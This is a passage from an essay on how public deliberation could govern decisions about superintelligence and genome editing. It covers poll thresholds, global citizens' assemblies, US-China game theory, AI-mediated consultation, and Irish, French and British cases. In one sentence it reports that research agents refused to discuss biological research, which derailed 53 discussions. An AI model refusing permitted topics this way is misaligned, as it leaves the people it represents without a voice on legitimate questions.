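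### What would count as "strong public buy-in"

The Statement on Superintelligence makes strong public buy-in a condition for lifting a prohibition, but does not define "strong public buy-in". Any definition involves political choices, so a legislature should set one before anybody has seen the results. The numbers here are a starting point for debating that definition.

**Sample.** The poll should cover all adults, because people who don't vote would bear the risk too. It should draw them at random from a list of addresses, since people who join online panels may differ from everyone else. With 2,000 replies, the margin of error is about two points, or somewhat more after weighting. A second random sample of 2,000 should be randomly split into a half that deliberates and a half that serves as controls. The margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about four and a half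 points. Other countries would need their own polls, because approval in one country doesn't establish approval in another.

**Wording.** The question should describe an actual proposal and make refusal easy:

> A company wants to build an AI system that would far exceed the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks. The attached page summarises what independent inspectors found in the company's safety plans and where they disagreed. Should the law allow the company to build it, keep the present ban and ask the public again in two years, or ban such systems permanently?

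Supporters and opponents should each write an alternative version, and the pollster should give each of the three versions to a random third of the sample. The lowest level of support should count as the result. Otherwise the outcome depends on which side writes more persuasively, as the two results for a temporary ban suggest. Splitting the sample widens the margin of error for each version to nearly four points, so a close result would require a larger sample.

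**Threshold.** A bare majority is too little for something that may be impossible to undo, while unanimity would let one person block it for ever. Many countries require two-thirds to change the constitution, and that is a sensible minimum here. It should mean two-thirds of everyone asked, with "don't know" counted as no consent. Because of the margin of error, each version would need about 70% to make it fairly certain that two-thirds of the public agreed. There should also be a majority in every large region and age group, and among supporters of each main party.

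Support among those who deliberated should also reach two-thirds. If the public is in favour but people turn against the system once they have heard the evidence, the support is too weak to rely on. If only the deliberators are in favour, the public has not yet been persuaded.

If the system could cure diseases, people would die under a high threshold while a third of the population withheld approval. Someone who thinks the danger is small will therefore want a lower threshold, and the legislature should debate that argument.

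**Stability.** The poll should run three times over at least a year, with the same wording, and pass each time, because opinion on AI changes quickly. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in under a year. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after improving for two years, especially among young adults. Similarly to the proposed poll, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put the same core questions about AI to about 1,300 adults in the spring and again in the summer. The organisers should also go back to the deliberators after six months to see whether their new opinions have lasted. A serious accident or a major change to the system should restart the process.

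Suppose support is 72% in January, 71% in July and 61% the following January, after an AI agent has shut down a hospital's computers. The system fails the test, even though a majority supported it each time and support averaged 68%.

The evidence from 2026 falls far short of this standard. In polls, more than half of registered voters oppose building superintelligence at all, but nobody has yet asked a random sample of the public to judge a specific system using inspectors' findings. The same polls don't show firm support for a permanent ban, since most voters preferred mandatory standards to even a temporary ban.

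## Extending deliberation to millions of people and across borders

Even a well-designed national poll would reach only a few thousand people in one country. A superintelligence could affect everyone alive, and people with edited genomes can move abroad and have children there. Two proposals from 2026 would involve people across the world in decisions about AI. One would consult hundreds of millions of people through chatbots. The other would use a much smaller global assembly to help rival countries slow AI development together.

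### Landemore's three tiers

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford who designs citizens' assemblies, published the larger plan in August 2026 as *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She had already called for a worldwide process in Fortune in 2023, in an article with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. She would prefer several years of in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, but she now doubts that there is time. She would therefore start with AI chatbots, the only channel that already reaches enough people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google's and Meta's chatbots have about as many.

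| Tier | What happens | Time | Claim to legitimacy | Weakness she concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot consultation | Chatbots ask users what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models draft a statement from the answers. | Months | A large share of humanity has contributed | The users may not be representative, the models have values of their own, and outsiders cannot easily see how answers became text |
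| Live online deliberation | People discuss the draft with one another, helped by AI facilitators | Longer, but still quick | Human beings have tested and corrected the models' reasoning | It is slower and harder to organise |
| Assemblies | Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, lead to a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts | Several years | Official standing, and arguments made by people from every region | There may not be time, and governments would have to supply the money and promise to act |

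A nurse in Lagos might tell a chatbot that no AI should decide alone who gets a hospital bed. If many others agreed, that statement would go into the draft. In the live sessions, a farmer in Peru might object that the nearest doctor is six hours away and that an AI's decision is better than none. A Nigerian assembly could later hear from hospitals and add an exception for emergencies, which the global assembly could accept or reject.

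Something like the live sessions has worked in one country, Taiwan. Tang describes in *Communal AI for a Plural World* (2025) how Taiwan sent 200,000 text messages to random telephone numbers to ask what to do about deepfake fraud, in which criminals imitate famous people in advertisements. From those who signed up, the organisers chose a group of 447 that matched the population on occupation, gender and location, and the group deliberated online in small groups. A global version would lack the common language and legislature that these participants had.

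Landemore accepts that the chatbot draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations built on these texts and corrected the exclusion. But those corrections took generations, and she argues for haste because there may be only a few years left.

Even a very large number of answers would not make up for leaving people out. Suppose 30% of the world's adults use the chatbots and 60% of them want AI to run hospitals, but only 40% of everyone else does. True support would be 46% (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40), but a survey of a hundred million users would put it at 60%, with almost no sampling error. Roughly a quarter of humanity is offline, and the big American chatbots do not officially operate in China. Landemore invites Chinese companies to join, and without them the consultation would miss most of a country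 that is essential to any agreement on superintelligence. Organisers could reduce the error by drawing a random sample of users and sending interviewers to people who have no chatbot. A few tens of thousands of answers collected that way would give a more accurate estimate than a hundred million volunteered ones.

Landemore would publish results by region, so that disagreements stay visible. She expects, for example, more concern with individual privacy in the West and more interest in development and control over data in Africa and India.

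The final text would have about the same force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gained influence over decades as governments and campaigners cited it. She adds that states refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips. Those penalties would take effect sooner, but the governments and companies that control the research and the chips would have to agree to impose them, and the consultation would not oblige them to.

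### A stag hunt between Washington and Beijing

Agreement on what AI is for would not by itself slow AI development. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress and promised independent evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. Eleven days later, Landemore and Tang explained in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* why such promises would not end the race. The companies compete with one another inside a larger contest between the United States and China. The main American argument against binding rules is that "if we slow down, China wins", and the companies would lose this excuse, their best one, if the larger contest eased.

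They compare both contests to a stag hunt, a parable from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a poorer but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that someone else will leave first.

The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate how this works. In each cell, the first number is what the United States gets and the second is what China gets.

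| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **The United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both countries slow down, each gets 4, and a country that switched to racing would get 3. If both race, each gets 2, and a country that slowed down alone would get 0. In either case, neither country gains by changing course alone, so the two can be stuck in a race that both would like to leave.

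Suppose Washington thinks China will slow down with probability *p*. Slowing down is then worth 4*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is *p* + 2. Slowing down is better only when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, so *p* must be above two-thirds. A government that is 60% confident its rival will slow down will therefore race, even though it would prefer that both slow down.

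Verification can raise *p* and also lower the confidence a government needs to slow down. If inspectors catch cheating early, the country that slowed down can speed up again before it falls far behind, so its worst result might be 1 instead of 0. Slowing down would then be worth 3*p* + 1, and the required confidence would fall from two-thirds to one-half.

Extra players make agreement harder. If a company has nine rivals and each has a 95% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all nine do is only 63% (0.95⁹).

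### When the stag hunt is the wrong game

The argument depends on the 4 being larger than the 3. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5, because the winner would dominate the world economy for decades. Then each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance can't solve it, because a government certain that its rival had slowed down would still do better by racing. Solving it would take a penalty for cheating. A 2-point penalty would reduce the 5 to 3 and restore the stag hunt.

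The value of a lead depends partly on how dangerous a government thinks the technology is. Suppose racing alone brings 6 points if the winner keeps control of its AI and −10 if it loses control, and the other numbers stay the same. With a 5% chance of losing control, the lead is worth 5.2 points on average, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 19% chance, it is worth about 3, and the game is a stag hunt. The game changes from one to the other at 12.5%. Two governments that estimate this risk differently from the same safety reports may therefore be playing different games.

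Landemore and Tang think the contest is a stag hunt that can be resolved through assurance rather than coercion. Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Wagman (2026) wants a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Her version is safer because it could still work if one government secretly valued a lead at 5, but it is harder to obtain because both governments would have to give somebody the power to apply the brakes.

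### Why assurance needs a witness

Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Verification means checking whether a company has kept to the agreed pace. The witness reports the result to people who have good reason to doubt everyone else involved.

The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could do some of the checking. But the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so rival companies have little reason to feel reassured, and rival governments have even less. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the inspectors tested the system the company is using, or that the transcript of a test is complete, as Tang points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026). Makers of ordinary software have partly solved this problem by publishing a digital fingerprint for each component, so anyone can check that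 two copies are identical.

Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the AI companies and national governments. It would let each party see that the others are still cooperating.

Suppose such an assembly meets in January and agrees that no company may let AI run a whole research project unsupervised. In June, a team of American, Chinese and Kenyan inspectors reports that a company in California has done so twice. The members question the inspectors and the company for three days, then publish their finding and the evidence in Washington and Beijing on the same morning. Neither government can edit the finding beforehand or claim that the company set its own thresholds.

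### Would a rival government believe them?

An assembly chosen by lottery has advantages as a witness. Its members don't depend on a company for their next contract, and nobody can spend years winning them over beforehand, because nobody knows who will be chosen. A finding signed by both Americans and Chinese would also be harder to dismiss than one from either side.

But a rival government most needs technical information. Chinese officials would want to know whether an American data centre is training a forbidden system, and a panel of a hundred citizens could learn this only from inspectors. On this question, the citizens' word would add little if the officials already trusted the inspectors, and would hardly change their minds if they didn't. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles with satellites and later with their own inspectors, without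 relying on a panel of ordinary people.

Members might also face consequences at home for their conclusions. A Chinese member might be punished for reporting that a Chinese laboratory had cheated, and an American member might face a hostile press for clearing the same laboratory. Secret voting protects members but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether anyone pressured them. Military projects would probably stay hidden altogether.

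A panel of American and Chinese citizens would reassure Beijing more than Washington. If the American members demanded restraint, that could become an election issue, so Beijing would learn something about what a future American government might do. Washington would learn less from the Chinese members, who could not remove their government.

The choice of organiser matters for the same reason. An article in Tech Policy Press contrasts a letter on AI governance, whose signatories came mostly from American and European institutions, with events in Shanghai the same month, where China and 28 other countries set up their own initiative. Many governments would see an assembly designed by Western universities and funded by Western foundations as representing one side. It would need Chinese and other non-Western organisers from the start, with a say over the briefing and the list of inspectors.

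Citizens are therefore better suited to setting rules for inspectors than to replacing them. They can set thresholds independently of companies, publish objections when a government blocks an inspection, and ask why nobody has tested a particular system. The inspectors should come from the countries that need to be reassured. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for binding rules: investors forced managers to replace the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer only after the treaty had set an end date. The treaty had no citizens' assembly, so it is better evidence for shared rules with deadlines than for citizens acting as witnesses.

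### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have already run small versions of such consultations. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans which rules a chatbot should follow. The participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. It then trained one small model on the public's list and another on the company's own list, and compared them.

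The two lists shared about half of their ideas. The public's list emphasised impartiality and making information accessible to disabled people more. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the public's model showed less social bias. Landemore treats this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate, though it comes from one small experiment with participants from one country.

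OpenAI began its Democratic Inputs to AI programme in the same year. It chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to build a prototype for consulting people on the rules AI should follow. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it never came close to what a company of OpenAI's reach could support. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge its models' answers, and compared their judgements with the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

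In Anthropic's largest exercise, late in 2025, an AI interviewer spoke to nearly 81,000 users of its chatbot, Claude, in 159 countries and 70 languages within a week. It asked how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The study shows that a company can quickly put open questions to tens of thousands of people, but the users did not deliberate, because they heard no evidence and never met one another.

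| Project | Participants | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | The experimental model stayed in the laboratory. For Claude 3, released in 2024, Anthropic adopted one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Ten teams and the people they consulted | No specific change to ChatGPT that OpenAI has traced to the prototypes |
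| OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | OpenAI revised some passages of the document and left out other suggestions |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 users of Claude | No published rule that Anthropic has traced to the answers |

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a few outside experts, but did not consult the public.

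### The charge of "participation-washing"

Mona Sloane and three colleagues warned in 2020 of "participation-washing" in machine learning, in which an organisation asks for people's views in order to look democratic but keeps every decision for itself. These consultations are open to that criticism, because the company chose the question, ran the analysis and decided what to adopt. They covered how a chatbot should behave, but not whether the company should build a more powerful system or how fast.

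A company that often consults the public may still exclude its most sensitive rules from consultation. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had run Meta's Community Forums for several years when journalists obtained Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, took the episode as a reminder that small groups of the same people often write such rules in private. Her criticism carries weight because she helps lead the lab.

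Defenders can reply that a pilot has to come before a binding process, and that the pilots had effects. One principle about disability reached a product with millions of users, which matters because disabled people have often been missing from discussions about technology. OpenAI also published changes it made in response to its survey, so outsiders can judge them. Without such experiments, there would be less evidence that consultation on this scale is possible.

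The reply was fairly good in 2023, but it gets weaker each year that a company runs another pilot without giving away more power. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a way to check progress with the Democracy Levels, a framework of milestones towards meaningfully democratic control of AI. An invited user can also look for two documents. One should be published before anyone answers and state which decision the answers will affect, and the other should be published afterwards and explain which popular suggestions the company refused and why. If the company publishes neither, it is using the participants for market research.

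### How an AI mediator works

Nobody can read a hundred million answers, so any consultation of this size depends on AI to combine them. The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and described in the journal *Science* in 2024. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, in groups of about five. The procedure went roughly like this:

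1. Each member privately wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafted many statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicted from each member's own words how that person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the rankings to find the strongest ones.
4. The members read the leading drafts, rated them and wrote criticisms of the winner.
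5. The model used the criticisms to produce revised drafts, and the members chose between them.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a real but modest difference from the 50% expected by chance, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The members heard no witnesses and did not talk to one another. They reacted to drafts, which is quicker than deliberation but does not require people to answer each other's reasons.

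The method has since spread beyond the laboratory. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, mention that the city government of Washington, D.C., used an AI-assisted platform for public discussion in 2025. In their own work, also mostly from Google DeepMind, an AI agent interviews a person and then argues on that person's behalf in a discussion with other people's agents, while another model writes the policy.

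### What happened when AI agents spoke for people

Anthis and colleagues first tested the system on simulated people, whose life stories a language model had written to match the American population. The simulated people held 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the participants already agreed. Real people who argue about a new technology for a weekend rarely agree so readily, so organisers who tested a controversial question on simulated citizens might conclude that it was uncontroversial.

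The researchers then forced the agents to disagree by having them divide a budget among four priorities, and ran nearly 6,000 discussions. They measured a person's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one that person wanted. If someone wanted shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settled on 25 each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. The score is 100 minus half of that total, or 80.

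People had more influence when they told their agents to write longer messages, to cooperate less or to ask for exact numbers. Agents that spoke later also did better, as did those built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Agents built on Mistral Large did worse than those built on the other four models tested. Being more or less logical made no significant difference. A participant who knew these tricks, or could pay for a better model, would gain an advantage unrelated to the quality of their argument. Organisers could remove some of this advantage by giving everyone the same model and word limit and randomising the speaking order.

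The researchers lost 53 discussions because the models refused to talk about biological research. An agent that refuses to discuss biology can't represent anyone in a debate about human enhancement, such as one on embryo editing.

In one study, 746 people tried three arrangements: speaking for themselves, sending an AI agent, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves. Agents came second, and closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and speaking for oneself, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But those who spoke for themselves did so with four AI agents and no other humans, so the study can't show how any of this compares with a real citizens' assembly. Agents can represent people's opinions but are less good at helping people think them through, since participants changed their views more when they took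 part themselves.

Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels object to simulations that replace citizens' own voices. Simulated people may help find faults in a briefing before a real panel sees it. They should not count as participants, because they bear none of the consequences and cannot complain that someone has misrepresented them.

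### Bias, lost minorities and nobody to blame

AI models introduce their own values into deliberation. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries. Many of the models gave more extreme answers than the average respondent, and some were more secular or more individualist than any society. Anthis and colleagues also cite research in which agents with assigned political positions moved towards their model's own leanings as a debate went on. A system could therefore soften a religious objection to editing embryos. To check for this, an organiser can run several statements with known authors through the system and ask those authors whether the results still reflect their views.

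Landemore suggests having several companies' models debate the draft, because their disagreements would leave a record of positions taken and abandoned. Using several models is better than using one, but a few companies would still control them all, and models trained on similar text may overlook the same things.

Minority views can also disappear from a summary when the model is unbiased. Suppose that two million of 100 million respondents are deaf people who reject gene editing to prevent deafness. A summary of the ten most common themes would leave out their view. A list of points that nearly everyone accepts similarly tends to omit the questions people most need to argue about. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, some participants wanted AI to put the common good before individual rights and others wanted the reverse. The constitution left out both views by design, because each divided the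 participants.

According to Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, such a summary should be faithful to what people said, keep their disagreements, let readers trace each claim back to the original answers, and allow the people it represents to challenge it. The answers should also be clearly connected to a decision. For the deaf respondents, this means a reader could click on "most people support preventing inherited conditions" and read the original answers of the two million who object. Those people could also demand a correction before the text is final.

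Assembly members can confront a human chair who drops a point from their report. If an AI model writes the report and drops the point, however, the company may blame the organiser's instructions, and the organiser may blame the model. A named person should therefore sign each summary and take responsibility for its mistakes. The organiser should also keep the answers, with names removed, so that another team can summarise them with a different model. If the two summaries differ on something important, neither is ready for a government to use.

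### The United Nations and the Citizens' Track

The most obvious official opportunity for a global process is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings reports that the General Assembly created it by resolution, following a promise made in 2024, and that the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the meeting. It is mainly a forum for governments. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue work towards a single framework with annexes that governments could negotiate and carry out. A global assembly's recommendations could feed into such annexes only if somebody were obliged to read them.

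A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of this process. About thirty organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and Ugandan Women in AI. It published a white paper in July, sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue at the end of that month, and held workshops in September on a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. The citizens' track is still an aim, as the UN has not given citizens a formal way to address governments.

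One of the supporters is the Global Citizens' Assembly, which grew out of an experiment before the UN climate summit of 2021. The experiment's organisers drew 100 points on the map by lottery, with densely populated places more likely to be chosen. Local organisations near each point then found a few candidates, and a second lottery chose one of them. Each of the 100 members represented roughly 80 million people, and China and India each had seats roughly in proportion to their populations. The members met online for about 68 hours, with interpreters, and sent a declaration to the summit, which had no duty to respond.

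In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) argue that a permanent global citizens' assembly could educate and involve millions of people in AI governance. When they wrote, the new assembly was starting with climate change, not AI. This order makes sense because the organisers can learn to handle languages and time zones on a subject that governments already meet about every year, but it delays deliberation about superintelligence.

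### The assembly on genome editing that never arrived

A similar plan for human enhancement came earlier. In 2020, John Dryzek and a group of scholars proposed in *Science* that at least 100 people from around the world, none of whom had worked or campaigned in the field, should deliberate on genome editing. Several countries would hold their own events before the global assembly.

Some of the national events took place, including an Australian citizens' jury in 2021 and the British jury of patients and relatives in 2022. The pandemic upset the timetable for the global assembly, which appears never to have taken place. The British jury could address its conclusions to the British government, because its question was about what that government should consider. Nobody can change the law on embryo editing for the whole world, so the global assembly would have had to address its conclusions to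 everyone.

The global event was probably harder to fund because no one had requested its advice, whereas a national research body can justify paying for an event that informs its own parliament. The plan's national events also differed so much that combining them would have been difficult. The British jury, for example, consisted of people with experience of genetic conditions and considered only serious disease. Organisers planning national assemblies on superintelligence as steps towards a global one should agree on a few identical questions before the first country starts, and find the body that will receive the answers.

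### Starting closer to home

Some critics think the search for one great assembly is a mistake. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on lotteries and deliberation. It favours studying the enduring publics through which people act together, and how AI might change them. A trade union or a disability organisation, for instance, still exists a year after its first meeting and can go back to a minister who has broken a promise, whereas the members of an assembly have usually dispersed by then.

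Local processes avoid some of this problem because the participants and the decision-makers live in the same place. Tech Policy Press lists several American examples, including a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish, the Common Ground Panels in Utah and Engaged California, a state programme that has asked residents how automation affects their work. In an interview, Tang (2026) gives another reason to start locally. Tang thinks the most important questions are who deploys an AI system, what they reward it for and whether people can challenge its decisions, and much of that happens in particular schools, hospitals and offices.

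Local deliberation suits questions like these:

- May a school district let pupils wear headbands that record attention from brain signals?
- Should a hospital offer memory implants to healthy people while patients are waiting?
- On what conditions should a county approve a data centre for training AI?

Of the local issues, the data centre is the most closely related to superintelligence. A county council can't decide whether anyone should build a superintelligent system, but it can refuse a building permit or, if state law allows, ask for a public record of how much computing power the site uses. The company can then apply to the next county, which might want the tax revenue. To prevent this, neighbouring counties could hold assemblies on the same question and publish common conditions before any of them receives an application.

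## Carrying results into parliaments, law and elections

A county council can copy its assembly's conditions into the next building permit, but national recommendations must pass through ministers, committee members, government lawyers and often two chambers of parliament before they become law. Any of these can weaken or drop them. How much survives depends partly on what politicians promised before the assembly met.

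### Four kinds of promise

| Promise | What lawmakers owe the assembly | Example | How it can disappoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | To receive the report | The British jury on embryo editing, 2022 | Nobody answers |
| Duty to reply | A public answer, with reasons for each refusal | The German-speaking region of Belgium, which set up a permanent citizens' council in 2019 | The reasons are vague |
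| Guaranteed vote | A recorded vote on each recommendation | The nearest example is the Irish parliamentary committee on abortion, 2017 | Party leaders tell members how to vote |
| Referendum | A ballot of all voters | British Columbia's assembly on its voting system, 2004 | Voters who never heard the evidence say no, or the threshold is too high |

None of these promises guarantees the result, because a parliament can't oblige its members to vote yes. British Columbia's assembly had the strongest of the four promises. The provincial government agreed in advance to hold a referendum on whatever voting system the assembly recommended, and nearly 58% of voters supported its choice in 2005. The proposal still failed, because the government had set a threshold of 60%.

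An assembly on superintelligence should be guaranteed at least a parliamentary vote on its recommendations. In most countries a company may try to build superintelligence unless parliament forbids it, so inaction by parliament has the same effect as permission. Citizens can also use a recorded vote to decide which representatives to question at the next election. For a narrower matter, such as who pays for the upkeep of brain implants, a duty to reply may be enough if a health minister can act without a new law.

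### Ireland votes on every recommendation

From 1983 the Irish constitution gave a fetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman, which made nearly all abortions illegal. In 2016 the government appointed a chair for a citizens' assembly, and organisers chose the other 99 members at random to reflect the population. According to the Council of Europe, the assembly could only advise. Its report went to a committee of both houses of parliament, which then advised the government, and any change to the constitution needed a referendum.

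After four weekends of evidence, the members spent a fifth weekend, in April 2017, revising the ballot papers and voting in secret. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) recorded 79 votes to 12 against keeping the clause unchanged, 50 to 39 for replacing or amending it, and 51 to 38 for a new text that authorised parliament to legislate. On the last day, 64% voted to make abortion lawful for any reason. Of these, 48% would allow it up to 12 weeks, 44% up to 22 weeks and 8% with no time limit. So about 31% of those voting (0.64 × 0.48) chose 12 weeks as the limit, although everyone in the 64% would allow abortion until at least that point.

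The parliamentary committee went through the recommendations one by one that December. The Irish Times' *How the Eighth Amendment committee voted* reports that the committee rejected only two, which would have allowed abortion for non-fatal foetal abnormalities and for socio-economic reasons. These had won 80% and 72% of the vote in the assembly. The committee accepted abortion up to 12 weeks because, it said, a law specifically for cases of rape and incest would be hard to write. Two-thirds of voters approved the constitutional change in May 2018, and by the end of that year parliament had legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

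Campaigners had worked for repeal for decades, and public opinion was already moving their way, so the assembly may not have persuaded the country. It probably had more influence on politicians, who learned that a randomly selected group of citizens would go further than many of them had dared to propose.

A later Irish assembly had less success. Bürgerrat's *"No" in referendums on gender equality* describes how 99 citizens made 45 recommendations in June 2021, which a parliamentary committee endorsed 18 months later. Voters rejected both of the constitutional amendments that followed on 8 March 2024. The assembly had met online and attracted little attention, and the political scientist Jane Suiter thinks the government chose the date too hastily. The government had also softened the assembly's wording on the state's duty to support carers, so part of what voters rejected was not what the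 assembly had recommended.

### France promises no filter

President Emmanuel Macron promised more than the Irish government had. After the "yellow vest" protests, which began over a fuel tax, he asked 150 randomly selected people how France could cut its emissions by 40%. He said he would submit their proposals "unfiltered" to parliament or a referendum. DW's *France's citizen climate assembly* (2021) reports that the citizens met for seven three-day weekends and published 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron refused three of them: a lower speed limit on motorways, a 4% tax on company dividends, and a new preamble to the constitution. By December he was complaining that the work of 150 citizens was not "the Bible or the Koran".

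The citizens met again in early 2021 to grade the government's response. According to Modern Ghana's *Citizens panel slams French government response*, their average grades for six themes ranged from 3.4 out of 10 for housing to 4.1 for governance. The government thought it had done far better. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith later made an independent count in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (2025).

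| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DW, February 2021 | Proposals included in the climate bill | About 40% |
| The French government, early 2021 | Proposals carried out or under way | 75 done and 71 under way, or 146 of 149 |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | Proposals carried out, as written or modified | 20% as written and 51% modified |

The government's total includes everything except the three proposals Macron had openly refused, and it treats work that had barely started as a success. The share in the bill understates the result, because some proposals went into budgets and decrees instead. That share is also uncertain, since Modern Ghana gives it as about 40 proposals, which would be 27%. The 2025 count is the most informative of the three because it separates proposals adopted as the citizens wrote them from those the government changed. In that count,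 29% of the proposals were not adopted in any form.

Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded more to detailed proposals. The citizens helped set the agenda too, because some of their ideas were new to the political debate. The preference for incentives is a problem for proposals on superintelligence, because a government might readily fund more safety research but drop a licensing rule from the same list. Members who want the rule should specify who inspects, what inspectors may demand and when the rule starts, so that it is harder to dismiss as vague.

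After the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, President Macron offered a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution, but both chambers of parliament first had to agree on the wording. They did not, and the government dropped the plan in July 2021. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, calls this a cautionary tale about a promise that the state could not keep. Organisers should therefore get each promise from whoever has the legal power to keep it.

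### Mitochondrial donation, from a public dialogue to eight births

No country appears to have legalised an enhancement of human embryos after a public dialogue. The closest completed case is mitochondrial donation in Britain. It prevents disease, so it is not an enhancement, but it changes what later generations inherit.

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a small amount of their own DNA. Faults in that DNA pass from mother to child and can cause anything from mild illness to early death. In pronuclear transfer, the version of mitochondrial donation that British doctors have used, a clinic removes the nuclear DNA from a donor's fertilised egg and replaces it with the nuclear DNA from the parents' fertilised egg. The child inherits almost all its DNA from its parents but has the donor's mitochondria, which a daughter will pass on to any children she has.

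Craven, Herbert and colleagues (2015) wrote *Research into Policy*, a history of the change in the law, to answer critics who thought Parliament had rushed it. They had a stake in the argument because their Newcastle team wanted to offer the treatment, but readers can check the dates they give.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2005 | The fertility regulator, the HFEA, licenses the Newcastle team's research |
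| 2008 | Parliament amends the law so that future regulations can permit the treatment |
| 2011–2014 | An expert panel publishes three reviews and finds no evidence that the technique is unsafe |
| 2012 | The Nuffield Council on Bioethics supports the treatment, and the HFEA consults the public |
| 2013 | The HFEA reports general support, and ministers decide to go ahead |
| 2014 | The government consults on draft regulations |
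| February 2015 | The House of Commons approves the regulations by 382 to 128 and the House of Lords by 280 to 48 |

The public dialogue cost £220,000 and had five parts, according to Participedia, an online collection of case studies:

- About 90 people, recruited to reflect a broad range of backgrounds, took part in workshops in Newcastle, Cardiff and London. Each group met twice, for about five hours. A scientist attended the first meeting and a bioethicist the second, when participants gave their views at three points in the day.
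- Interviewers put ten questions to a representative sample of 979 people.
- Two public meetings attracted 92 people.
- An open questionnaire drew 1,836 responses.
- Six people affected by mitochondrial disease joined a focus group, and a seventh gave a telephone interview.

The workshop groups broadly supported the treatment, with conditions. They wanted its safety assessed more fully first. They also wanted regulated clinics to offer counselling and explain the risks, and the National Health Service to provide the treatment free. Doctors were to use the technique to produce a healthy child "and for no other purpose". The HFEA included matching safeguards in its advice to ministers.

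One weakness was that no scientist came to the second meetings, although participants still had scientific questions. Organisers who cover the facts on one day and the ethics on another should keep a scientist available on both.

### The consultation that said no

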